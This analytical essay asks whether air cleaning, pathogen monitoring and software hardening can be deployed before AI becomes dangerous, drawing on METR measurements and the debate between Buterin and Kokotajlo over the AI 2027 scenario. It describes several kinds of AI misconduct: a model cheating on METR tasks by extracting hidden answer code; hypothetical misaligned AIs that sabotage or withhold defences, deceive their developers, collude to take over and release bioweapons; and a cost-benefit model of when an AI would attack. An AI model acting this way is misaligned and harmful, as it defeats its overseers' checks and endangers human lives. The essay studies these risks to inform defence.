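# Can protective technology be built and paid for before an AI crisis?

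## Protective technology, deployment lag and the pace of AI

Protective technology makes people or systems harder to harm without adding much power to attack. The usual examples are air filters, monitoring for new pathogens and software with few exploitable flaws. Each could reduce the harm from an attack by a hostile AI, or by people using one. But an air filter or a software fix protects nobody until it is installed, so the question is whether people can deploy enough of these protections before AI becomes dangerous enough to make them necessary.

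Much of the debate refers to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and co-authors published in April 2025. In its "race" branch, the United States doesn't slow down because it is too focused on beating China, and it ends up with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. For some months this AI covers the land around human settlements with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 people are in its way, so it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities. These infect almost everyone before they turn lethal, and most people die within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as those in bunkers and submarines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, quotes the passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), where he argues that defences could improve alongside the attacker.

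The same defences matter even if no AI ever turns hostile. A filter traps airborne particles whoever released them, and it works on natural outbreaks too. Misuse by people probably also means the defences are needed sooner. A terrorist group needs only an AI that is good at biology or hacking, whereas the AI in the scenario also needs robots, factories and some confidence that it can do without people. But human attackers have far fewer resources than a superintelligence, so a defence that stops half of their attacks is worth more against them.

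### Three kinds of protection

Air cleaning works even when no one knows that an outbreak has begun. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters trap particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates airborne microbes. All three methods lower the reproduction number (R), the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, so air cleaning can end an epidemic without preventing every infection.

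Detecting a pathogen early gives people more time to respond. PCR tests look for known genetic sequences, so they can miss a new pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. But the extra time helps only if people use it to isolate, close public places or hand out masks.

Software hardening protects power grids, hospitals and water systems, as well as the other defences, since an attacker who can break into a city's pathogen monitoring can switch it off. The strongest method is formal verification, which uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its written specification. The usual method is to find and fix flaws, but this leaves machines exposed during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming available and being installed.

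### The stages of deployment lag

Deployment lag is the time from when a technology works to when it is used widely enough to protect people. It has seven stages, and a germicidal lamp for classrooms would go through all of them.

The lamp kills microbes on a laboratory bench, but it must first be designed as a fixture that an electrician can hang from a ceiling. Tests must then show that it cleans the air in a real room without harming the eyes or skin of the children under it. The next step is a standard for how much clean air a classroom needs. Without one, a head teacher cannot compare two sellers' claims, and no building code can require either product.

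Funding, the fourth stage, is a particular problem for protective technology because much of it is a public good. A public good benefits people who did not pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Buyers acting alone therefore buy too little of it.

Manufacturing protective equipment requires factories and parts, and in an emergency every country orders at once. The equipment must then be installed building by building, and the supply of electricians limits the pace. It also needs continual upkeep because lamps dim and filters clog, and if somebody switches a system off to save electricity and leaves it off, it will give no protection in an attack.

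Software fixes need no manufacturing stage, since copying them costs almost nothing. The delay comes instead from administrators, who must test each fix against their own systems and find a time to restart them. In December 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, *AI #197*, that three US government bodies had issued a joint statement on recent cryptographic advances. He reported that the government and eight large firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid transition to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should hold even against quantum computers. That transition depends on deployment, because the newer methods don't protect a machine still running the old ones.

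The stages can overlap. A government can pay for factories before the trials are over, at the risk of wasting the money, and AI may shorten some stages far more than others. How much coverage counts as "widely enough" also varies by technology. Each room with cleaned air lowers R a little, so even partial air cleaning helps. A few well-placed sampling sites might be enough for an early warning. In software, however, one neglected machine can let an intruder into a whole network.

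### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR gives a model over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model should succeed half the time.

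To find it METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 instead gives the stricter 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. People often misread the number as the time a model can work unattended, or as evidence that it can do whatever an office worker does in two hours. The second reading is too broad because METR's tasks come with clear criteria that a computer can check, and METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project.

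Growth has still been very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In the January 2026 release of its current task suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days from data since 2024, though in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Most later estimates are somewhat longer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, settled on 4 to 4.5 months, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports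 3.6 months from METR's November update.

These differences become large over a deployment lag. The last column, calculated from the doubling time, shows the factor by which the tasks within AI's reach will have grown if a defence takes three years to install and the trend holds throughout, which is a large assumption.

| Reading | Doubling time | Growth over a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, data since 2019 | 7 months | about 35 times |
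| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | about 250 to 500 times |
| Faisal, November 2026 | 3.6 months | about 1,000 times |
| METR, January 2026, data since 2024 | 89 days | about 5,000 times |

Recent values deserve less trust than older ones. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Cheating caused a different problem in June. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated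 horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

METR responded in November with harder tasks that were much longer and more open-ended, described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Faisal writes that the best models now finish tasks that take a human about a work week. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, although the staff rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below" it.

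Figures from inside the AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own research, estimates that agents succeed at 46% of tasks that need two to four hours of human work and 35% of those that need four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to calculate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times too long.

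Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers take. By that conversion, a work week for the testers is four hours for an expert, which is close to the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time. At 80% success a three- to fourfold gap remains, so Naam is right to that extent that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. His claim that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the forecasts is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own data, in which success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

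### How much time the forecasts leave

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the fast end of the range of forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

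This was a sudden move. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress on measurable quantities running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

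METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds most. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI itself. If AI speeds up the making of better AI, progress accelerates and the old doubling times are too long.

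But outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are still quite uncertain how to interpret what they saw. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling may contain errors. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer. Their forecast moved this far in three months, largely on evidence the public cannot see, and it could move back.

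Slower forecasts start from the older trend, a doubling every seven months. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin, who expects superhuman AI later than 2027, wrote that if this trend continued without limit, AI could do the equivalent of a whole human career on its own by the mid-2030s. The trend has since steepened to a doubling every 3.6 months. A career is about 80,000 working hours, or eleven doublings from a work week, so at the newer rate AI would reach that length in early 2030.

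Some people expect a longer wait because they doubt that the trend measures the right thing. Buterin reports their argument that today's language models match patterns, that original thought is different in kind, and that automating it may take techniques researchers barely know how to start developing. This argument is consistent with a wait of decades, without implying a particular date. METR's November results lend it some support because the models did worse on work that called for judgment, though the newest models had improved even there within a year.

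An attack through misuse could come before any of these dates, while *AI 2027* as written leaves a few years between superhuman AI and the killing. Counted from December 2026, the dates still give a rough range for preparation time, from about one year to eight or nine years on the seven-month trend, and decades if the doubters are right about original thought. A five-year refit of public buildings would miss a 2027 deadline but meet one in the mid-2030s with a few years to spare. A government that wrongly prepares for 2027 will have bought filters early and must maintain them for years, though they will clean the air in the meantime, while one that wrongly prepares for the mid-2030s may have no filters when the crisis comes.

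## The case that defences can keep pace

The estimate that a refit would take five years assumes that people keep installing things at today's speed. Buterin's main objection to *AI 2027* is that Kokotajlo and his co-authors apply that limit to defenders but not to the attacker. In *My response to AI 2027*, he points out that the leading AI rapidly gains enormous economic and destructive powers while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and nanobots are an emerging technology by 2030. A civilisation with those tools would probably also have improved the ventilation in its schools.

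Buterin accepts the scenario's technology and asks whether the AI's attempt to kill people would succeed. He leaves aside when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default, so his objection could hold even if the scenario's dates are right.

### The biological argument

He proposes three layers of protection against an engineered pandemic. The first is cleaner indoor air. The second is automatic testing that detects infections within hours, so that people can quarantine. The third is treatment that strengthens the immune system in general, which he expects to be safer than the COVID-19 vaccines and easier to make locally. He expects easy gains because humans evolved when there were about 8 million of them, living mostly outdoors. This is an intuition about evolution, and he cites no trial to support it.

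His rough figures are a fourfold cut in transmission from better air, threefold from prompt knowledge of infection and 1.5-fold from a stronger immune response. Put another way, clean air prevents three of every four infections, testing prevents two of every three that remain, and immunity prevents one in three of the rest. Together they give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

so R falls to an eighteenth of its starting value. Buterin rounds this to "perhaps 10-20x" and says it would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

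Measles is the hardest test, because epidemiologists usually give it an R of 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. The full stack would divide that by 18, leaving an R of 0.67 to 1. This is barely enough at the top of the range, since at 1 each case still replaces itself. A tenfold cut, the low end of Buterin's estimate, would leave an R of 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. The original strain of COVID-19, with an R of roughly 2 to 3, would be much easier to stop, since the fourfold cut from air measures alone would end its spread.

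These figures also assume that each layer reaches everyone. If each covered only a random half of the occasions on which people infect each other, clean air would prevent 37.5% of infections instead of 75%, testing would prevent a third and immunity a sixth. The total reduction would drop from 18-fold to about 2.9-fold.

| Protection in place | Total reduction | Measles, if R starts at 12 | Measles, if R starts at 18 |
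|---|---|---|---|
| Better air | 4-fold | 3 | 4.5 |
| Better air and prompt testing | 12-fold | 1 | 1.5 |
| All three layers | 18-fold | 0.67 | 1 |
| All three layers, each at half coverage | 2.9-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 |

So a half-finished programme gives far less than half the protection, and against the most contagious diseases most of the benefit comes near the end of the roll-out. Overlap between the layers would further reduce their combined effect. If people in quarantine mostly infect their families, office filters won't prevent the infections that remain. The fourfold figure for air is only Buterin's estimate, and it depends on how much clean air buildings can deliver.

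An attacker could start with many infections at once, as the AI in the scenario does. When R is below 1, each initial case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself. At an R of 0.67 that is three, so a release that directly infected a million people would infect about three million in total. That would be a catastrophe, but the scenario depends on almost everyone being infected.

The attack would also have to go unnoticed. Buterin thinks that with enough real-time sequencing, a weapon could hardly reach the whole world without setting off alarms, even if the attacker used several pathogens and chemicals that become dangerous only in combination. He concedes that these defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. He doubts that either could bring the sudden, complete victory in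 the scenario, and finds it easier to imagine a defence against them, though he says little about what that defence would be.

### Who would install the filters

Buterin grants that many of these measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, where people are slow and large parts of government still run on paper. But he argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario is not set in today's world, and that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

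Fitting lamps and filters is a much smaller job than covering the countryside with factories, which takes mines, power and vast numbers of robots. The lamps and filters need only a small share of those robots, and the buildings already exist. Anyone who expects the factories to be built therefore has to explain what would delay the filters. Buterin also expects an economy run by robots to make most equipment locally, without global supply chains, and thinks people might then wear a device that prints and injects treatments as new infections appear.

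But Buterin's reply works only if the robots arrive before the attack. If AI can help design a pathogen years before robots can install lamps, electricians will still have to install them at their usual pace. People would be in that position if a terrorist group used AI to attack in the next few years. Buterin's reply is therefore a much stronger answer to *AI 2027* than to concerns about misuse.

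It also needs a second-strongest AI that is close behind the first and willing to help people. Critics answer that the leading AIs might join forces. Buterin accepts the first condition, writing that defence is unrealistic in precisely those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore thinks it is risky for American laboratories to race to beat China, and risky to oppose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He favours public programmes that spread AI widely, but he does not think openness alone makes faster progress at the frontier good.

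### Why partial protection could be enough

Buterin's standard for defences is that a biological attack by an AI should have a high chance of at least partly failing. An AI that already holds a powerful position would then have a strong reason not to attack. He does not expect people to come through such a war unharmed.

A simple model shows why the existing position matters. Let S be the value to the AI of carrying on as it is, W the value of a successful attack and L the value of a failed one. If the attack succeeds with probability p, it pays only when pW + (1 − p)L is greater than S, or

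p > (S − L) / (W − L)

Suppose W is 100, L is 0 and the AI already runs so much of the economy that S is 90. The AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. Defences that lowered that chance from 99% to 85% would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed.

By the same formula, an attacker with nothing to lose is hard to deter. For a terrorist group, S may be close to L, so even a small chance of success is enough to justify an attack. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down next week is in a similar position. The AI in the scenario Buterin was answering already dominates the world by 2030, so it has a lot to lose, and deterrence is at least relevant to that case.

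### The three preconditions

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* sets out three preconditions for collective defences to survive long enough to work. The first is that local authorities, human or AI, control physical security, so that the hostile AI does not already command the police and the anti-drone systems. Buterin thinks this condition may or may not hold. Some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones, and he worries that governments will lazily all come to depend on a single supplier such as Palantir, an American data-analysis company.

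The second precondition is that the hostile AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once. Buterin is more optimistic about software security than most experts because he expects that developers will eventually use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He adds that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes.

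People must also still want to defend themselves. An AI with enough control over what people read and hear might persuade them that defence is unnecessary and that anyone attempting it is a criminal. Buterin proposes a more fragmented internet and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and is loyal to them. He cites a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, which scans for dubious links and rumours on the user's phone. He admits that getting everyone to adopt such tools would be very difficult on the scenario's timeline, but suggests that it may be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions. Many of those he knows already consult several AIs.

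All three preconditions have to hold at once. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all three holding would be only about 51%. They are probably not independent, since an AI that could break into most computers would also find it easier to control the news and the police.

These worries explain why Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Stopping attackers before they strike seems to require a dominant power to monitor everybody. Rival states would resist that, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. It could do much less harm with hijacked air filters.

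### From d/acc to the present

The preference is older than *AI 2027*. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, introduced defensive acceleration, or d/acc, as a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted markets to push technology forward with little restraint. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the profit motive alone would not choose the right technologies. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential, and he credits the core idea to earlier work on "differential technology development" in the effective altruist movement. He added the political claim that places that are easy to defend can have freer government, as in mountainous Switzerland, which has very strong local democracy.

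The essay divides defence into four kinds: resilient physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and "info-defence", which covers problems such as misinformation, where people may disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin was already paying for some of these defences through Balvi, an organisation funded by a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency. Balvi backs research on far-UVC lamps, air filtering, cheap rapid tests and open-source vaccines. His model was the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water. PopVax, one of the vaccine projects he listed in 2023, was still preparing for clinical trials in Australia in March 2026, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026).

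Buterin was optimistic in 2023 partly because of history. He wrote that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes if people make the effort, as they did with smog and the ozone layer. But people had many years to act on those problems after the damage was visible, which they would not have in a sudden biological attack.

He took up the question of time in January 2025. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, reports that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that defences would be a fine plan with half a century to build them, but that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so people also had to slow the dangerous technology down. He answered with two measures that might buy time:

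- Legal liability for AI users, deployers and developers, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.
- If liability proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies signed an approval every week.

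He thought a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He also called both measures stopgaps, because whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do about five years later.

In the same essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Widespread air filtering has already reduced transmission, so R falls below 1 if 60% of people follow simple rules on masks and staying home. Six months after that essay, he described a scenario with similar defences in place by 2030, but only because he adopted the pace of AI progress in *AI 2027*.

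Buterin's statements in 2026 put more emphasis on gaining time. In September he still maintained that computer security naturally favours defenders, and pointed out that almost 90% of his net worth was in cryptocurrency. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that he made this conditional on developers changing how they build software. A month later he warned that AI-driven mathematics could seriously weaken lattice cryptography within two years. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on lattices, so some of the new defences may need replacing. He still told cryptocurrency holders not to rush. The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026) reports that botched migrations had cost him more than hacks had.

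Vitalik Buterin has remained wary of centralised ways to slow AI down. He argued in a post that large political campaigns for AI safety could produce authoritarian results. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* covers the post and reports that he had recently committed about $40 million for secure hardware and systems. In his latest statement, he objected to a plan for safety-minded laboratories to win a closed AI race and then push for a worldwide halt, because it could put decisions about advanced AI in very few hands. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he wants defensive capacity and open-weight models spread more widely instead.

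On 3 November, *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Buterin considered putting a brake on AI hopeless. Five days later he wrote that building data centres more slowly would probably be good, because "we need all the time we can get to better harden the world". The two views only appear to conflict, since slower construction is a more modest measure than a general brake. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) gives his reasoning that better algorithms will let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. The slowdown would therefore gain at most about two years, less than half the time needed for a five-year refit of public buildings.

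## The case that defences would come too late

A day after Buterin's essay appeared, Kokotajlo copied it to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and commented on it passage by passage. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he grants that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, and that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could install the countermeasures fast enough. But he doubts that such a rival would exist by then.

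### A six-month lead

Kokotajlo rejects Buterin's criticism that the scenario lets only the leading AI progress. Astonishing technologies appear in 2028 and 2029, but nearly all come from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent, the scenario's leading American and Chinese companies. He imagines these companies absorbing or squashing their competitors during 2028. Even if the technology to cure ageing existed, there might then be nobody both able and willing to fit the lamps. He admits that the race branch doesn't describe this consolidation, so Buterin had found a real gap in the text, though a fixable one.

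If a friendly rival did survive, it would probably be behind. Kokotajlo thinks a lead of six months is already too big, because the stronger AI could sabotage the countermeasures or think of a strategy the defenders had missed. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to put that company more than three months behind.

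Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag seems fine, since rolling out physical infrastructure takes years and so does an AI takeover. The scenario's dates support him. OpenBrain decides in late 2027 that its AIs are safe, and the attack comes about two and a half years later, in mid-2030. A friendly AI six months behind would have two years to install defences, and one three months behind would have two and a quarter. Either period is far too short for a five-year refit but ample if robots can do the work in one year, so the speed of installation matters much more here than the length of the lag.

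The lead matters more for discovering new kinds of attack. If AI makes research ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of research at the old pace. A defender six months behind could install every lamp on schedule and still face a weapon that lamps don't stop. Davidson's answer therefore works only for defences against known threats, so Kokotajlo's worry still applies to unknown ones.

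Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, makes a stronger version of this argument in his reply to Kokotajlo's post. He thinks that even if attacks using biotechnology, hacking and persuasion might each fail, as Buterin argues, a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of. This is hard to rebut because he names no method. But it is a weak reason to leave known methods undefended, because an AI that had to give up a fast, cheap weapon for a slower or more conspicuous one would give people longer to notice.

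### Defences designed by the attacker

Demski has a second objection, which I find more troubling for Buterin's case than the first.

In the scenario, all the new defensive technology comes from AI, and the best AIs are allied with one another. If a defence stood in the way of a takeover, these AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo makes the same point about Buterin's idea of a wearable device that prints treatments on demand. Only OpenBrain's AIs and their derivatives could develop it, and they would sabotage it if that helped their long-term plans.

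Davidson thinks an AI would find it hard to hold back good ideas for defences without giving itself away. Suppose OpenBrain's staff want better defences because they don't want to die. They could ask an early AI for its 50 most promising ideas and have human experts separately draw up their own 50. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the staff could train the AI to stop holding back. Davidson concedes that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that it's unclear how much doing so would help.

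Kokotajlo replies with an analogy to OpenAI. He argues that if its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, they would put some of the company's resources into better corporate governance and lobby to make it mandatory for everyone. Outside experts could easily list ten good measures that OpenAI isn't taking, but there is no consensus that the omissions prove bad intent, so the company can get away with doing something vaguely related. A misaligned AI could likewise run a showy programme of defensive projects that left out the ones that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that the AI was hostile, but they couldn't persuade enough of their colleagues to act.

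Lukas Finnveden, another researcher on AI risk, takes a position between the two. He thinks a few non-profits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the American government and most of civil society acting together would have a substantial one. A company's power over its own AIs seems to him closer to the second case. He expects Davidson's test would work fairly well if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and carried it out. Kokotajlo calls this fair. He had been imagining that the leaders would trust their AI and worry about competitors, terrorists and China, and that only a few junior employees would fear the AI.

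So both sides can accept the test, but they disagree about whether anyone in charge would be suspicious enough to run it. Neither side mentions that the test is limited because human experts can notice a missing defence only if they can think of it themselves, which is easy for air cleaning and much harder for something invented in 2029.

Sabotage is a smaller problem for simple equipment. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, suggests that an AI could invent a deadly virus and then supply filters that stop every virus except that one. This would be hard to do with a fibre filter, because it catches particles mainly according to their size, and a technician with a particle counter can check it without help from AI. It would be much easier with a drug that adjusts the immune system. The risk of sabotage is therefore a reason to install simple, checkable defences early, before people depend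 on AI to design or fit them.

Finnveden also worries that several misaligned AIs would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why they wouldn't deal with people instead. One AI that changed sides could expose all the others, perhaps while there was still time to prepare. People can also back their offers with courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to believe each other's promises. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks there is less than a 50% chance that people would make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even if such an offer would be enough. Davidson answers that an AI with modest wants might accept much less, and that a few people could make the offer without everyone's agreement.

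### Waiting for the first disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people would build the defences even if nobody sabotaged them. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, written before he had read Buterin's essay, he repeated a challenge he had made more generally. If defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that COVID-19 didn't even lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences.

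The claim is that people rarely build defences before the first disaster, and often don't build them afterwards either. Because this is a claim about how people behave, evidence can settle it better than argument can. His examples are weak support for both parts. Few people saw AI-induced psychosis coming, whereas experts have warned about pandemics for decades. Closing down a field of research requires governments to stop scientists from doing their work, which is a different task from buying air filters. A list of famous failures also leaves out the disasters that preparation prevented. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before the year 2000, for example, although it helped that they knew the exact date of the problem.

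A fairer test would count how many of the defences that experts recommended before a disaster came into wide use, both before it and in the years after. Masks, vaccines and school ventilation suit this test well because the threat was familiar, much of the equipment existed, and after 2020 a pandemic was no longer hypothetical.

In *AI 2027* the AI waits until it expects to win, so there may be no earlier disaster to learn from, and people who build defences only in response to one would never build them. Terrorists using AI are more likely to fail or partly succeed a few times first. If Yudkowsky is right only that people won't build defences before a disaster, they could still build them against misuse after an early attack, though too late for its victims. If he is also right that they won't build them afterwards, both the AI and the terrorists would find people unprotected.

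### Surviving a strike and winning a war

Much of the apparent disagreement between Buterin and Kokotajlo comes from two meanings of success. Defences succeed in the weak sense if they prevent a sudden and total victory by the AI, and in the strong sense if they also keep people from losing the war that follows.

Kokotajlo largely concedes the weak sense. He agrees that Buterin's three preconditions could be enough to stop a decapitation strike, and his gut feeling is that real events would be messier than the scenario, which was kept short and simple. He does not concede the strong sense. He argues that France might have a power grid and a network that even a superintelligence couldn't hack, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Once the American government and the company that built the first superintelligence both trust it,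 and it is deceiving them, he thinks the AI has both greater skill and the stronger position.

Finnveden notes that Buterin's condition that security be controlled locally is meant to address this problem, since it implies that no single AI would command all the armed forces. Finnveden doubts that AI-run police could compete with an AI-run national military, but he thinks the government might well buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems would run different units. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could arm itself in a way that would still work if all of OpenBrain's AIs were found to be misaligned. He expects that it won't, because doing so would slow it down against China, officials have believed since late 2027 that the AIs are safe, and the AIs are superhuman lobbyists.

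The distinction weakens Buterin's argument from deterrence. The 90% threshold in the earlier example assumed that a failed attack was worth nothing to the AI. But if a failed first strike leads to a long war that the AI will probably win, failure might be worth 80 to it. With its present position still worth 90 and a successful attack 100, the threshold becomes

(90 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 50%

Defences that cut the chance of a clean victory to 85% would then no longer deter the AI. If failure were worth more than 90, the value of not attacking, the AI would do better to attack at any odds. Air filters and early warning can therefore save many lives in a first strike, but they deter an AI only if it has something to fear from the war afterwards. A terrorist group has no robot army to keep fighting with after a first strike, so against misuse people mostly need defences that succeed in the weak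 sense, by saving lives.

Kokotajlo would rather protect potential victims than go after attackers where both are possible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks protecting everyone from superintelligence is also infeasible. In his view, it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but the most powerful ones at any given time must be trustworthy.

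### A scenario in which defence works

Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*. It would have a page on the defences that people can start on now, a page on where events diverge from the original, and one to three pages on how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over, continuing to about 2035. He predicted that this would expose problems of timing. He suspected, for example, that nobody could build AI analysts good enough to protect decision-makers from manipulation until 2028, and that by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried to build them. He added that he hoped he was wrong.

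The demand for a dated story is reasonable, because such a story can show that defences which each look feasible alone would have to arrive in an impossible order. But a story can also fail because its author chose an implausible turn of events, and that failure is weak evidence about whether filters work.

One reader's version of the story shows the difficulty. In it, household and military robots kill people in 2028, the public becomes alarmed, and the United States and China agree to a pause after a man-made pandemic. Better defences contribute little to this outcome. Kokotajlo found the story somewhat plausible until early 2028. He objected that the AIs then behave like psychopaths, whereas a misaligned AI would have every reason to do its job well until it expected to win. Without those killings, the story has no warning to bring about the pause.

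The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, made a more organised effort. With input from Buterin and others, it published *AI Pathways*, which describes two possible futures up to 2035. The Future of Life Institute dates the project to August 2025 and describes one of the two as a d/acc future. The Foresight Institute says they are starting points for critique, not predictions, so they don't show that defences would probably arrive in time.

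Buterin wrote that his arguments become stronger if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive, and Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more time to develop and deploy defences. Kokotajlo also said that he and his co-authors had not really expected events to move quite as fast as in *AI 2027*.

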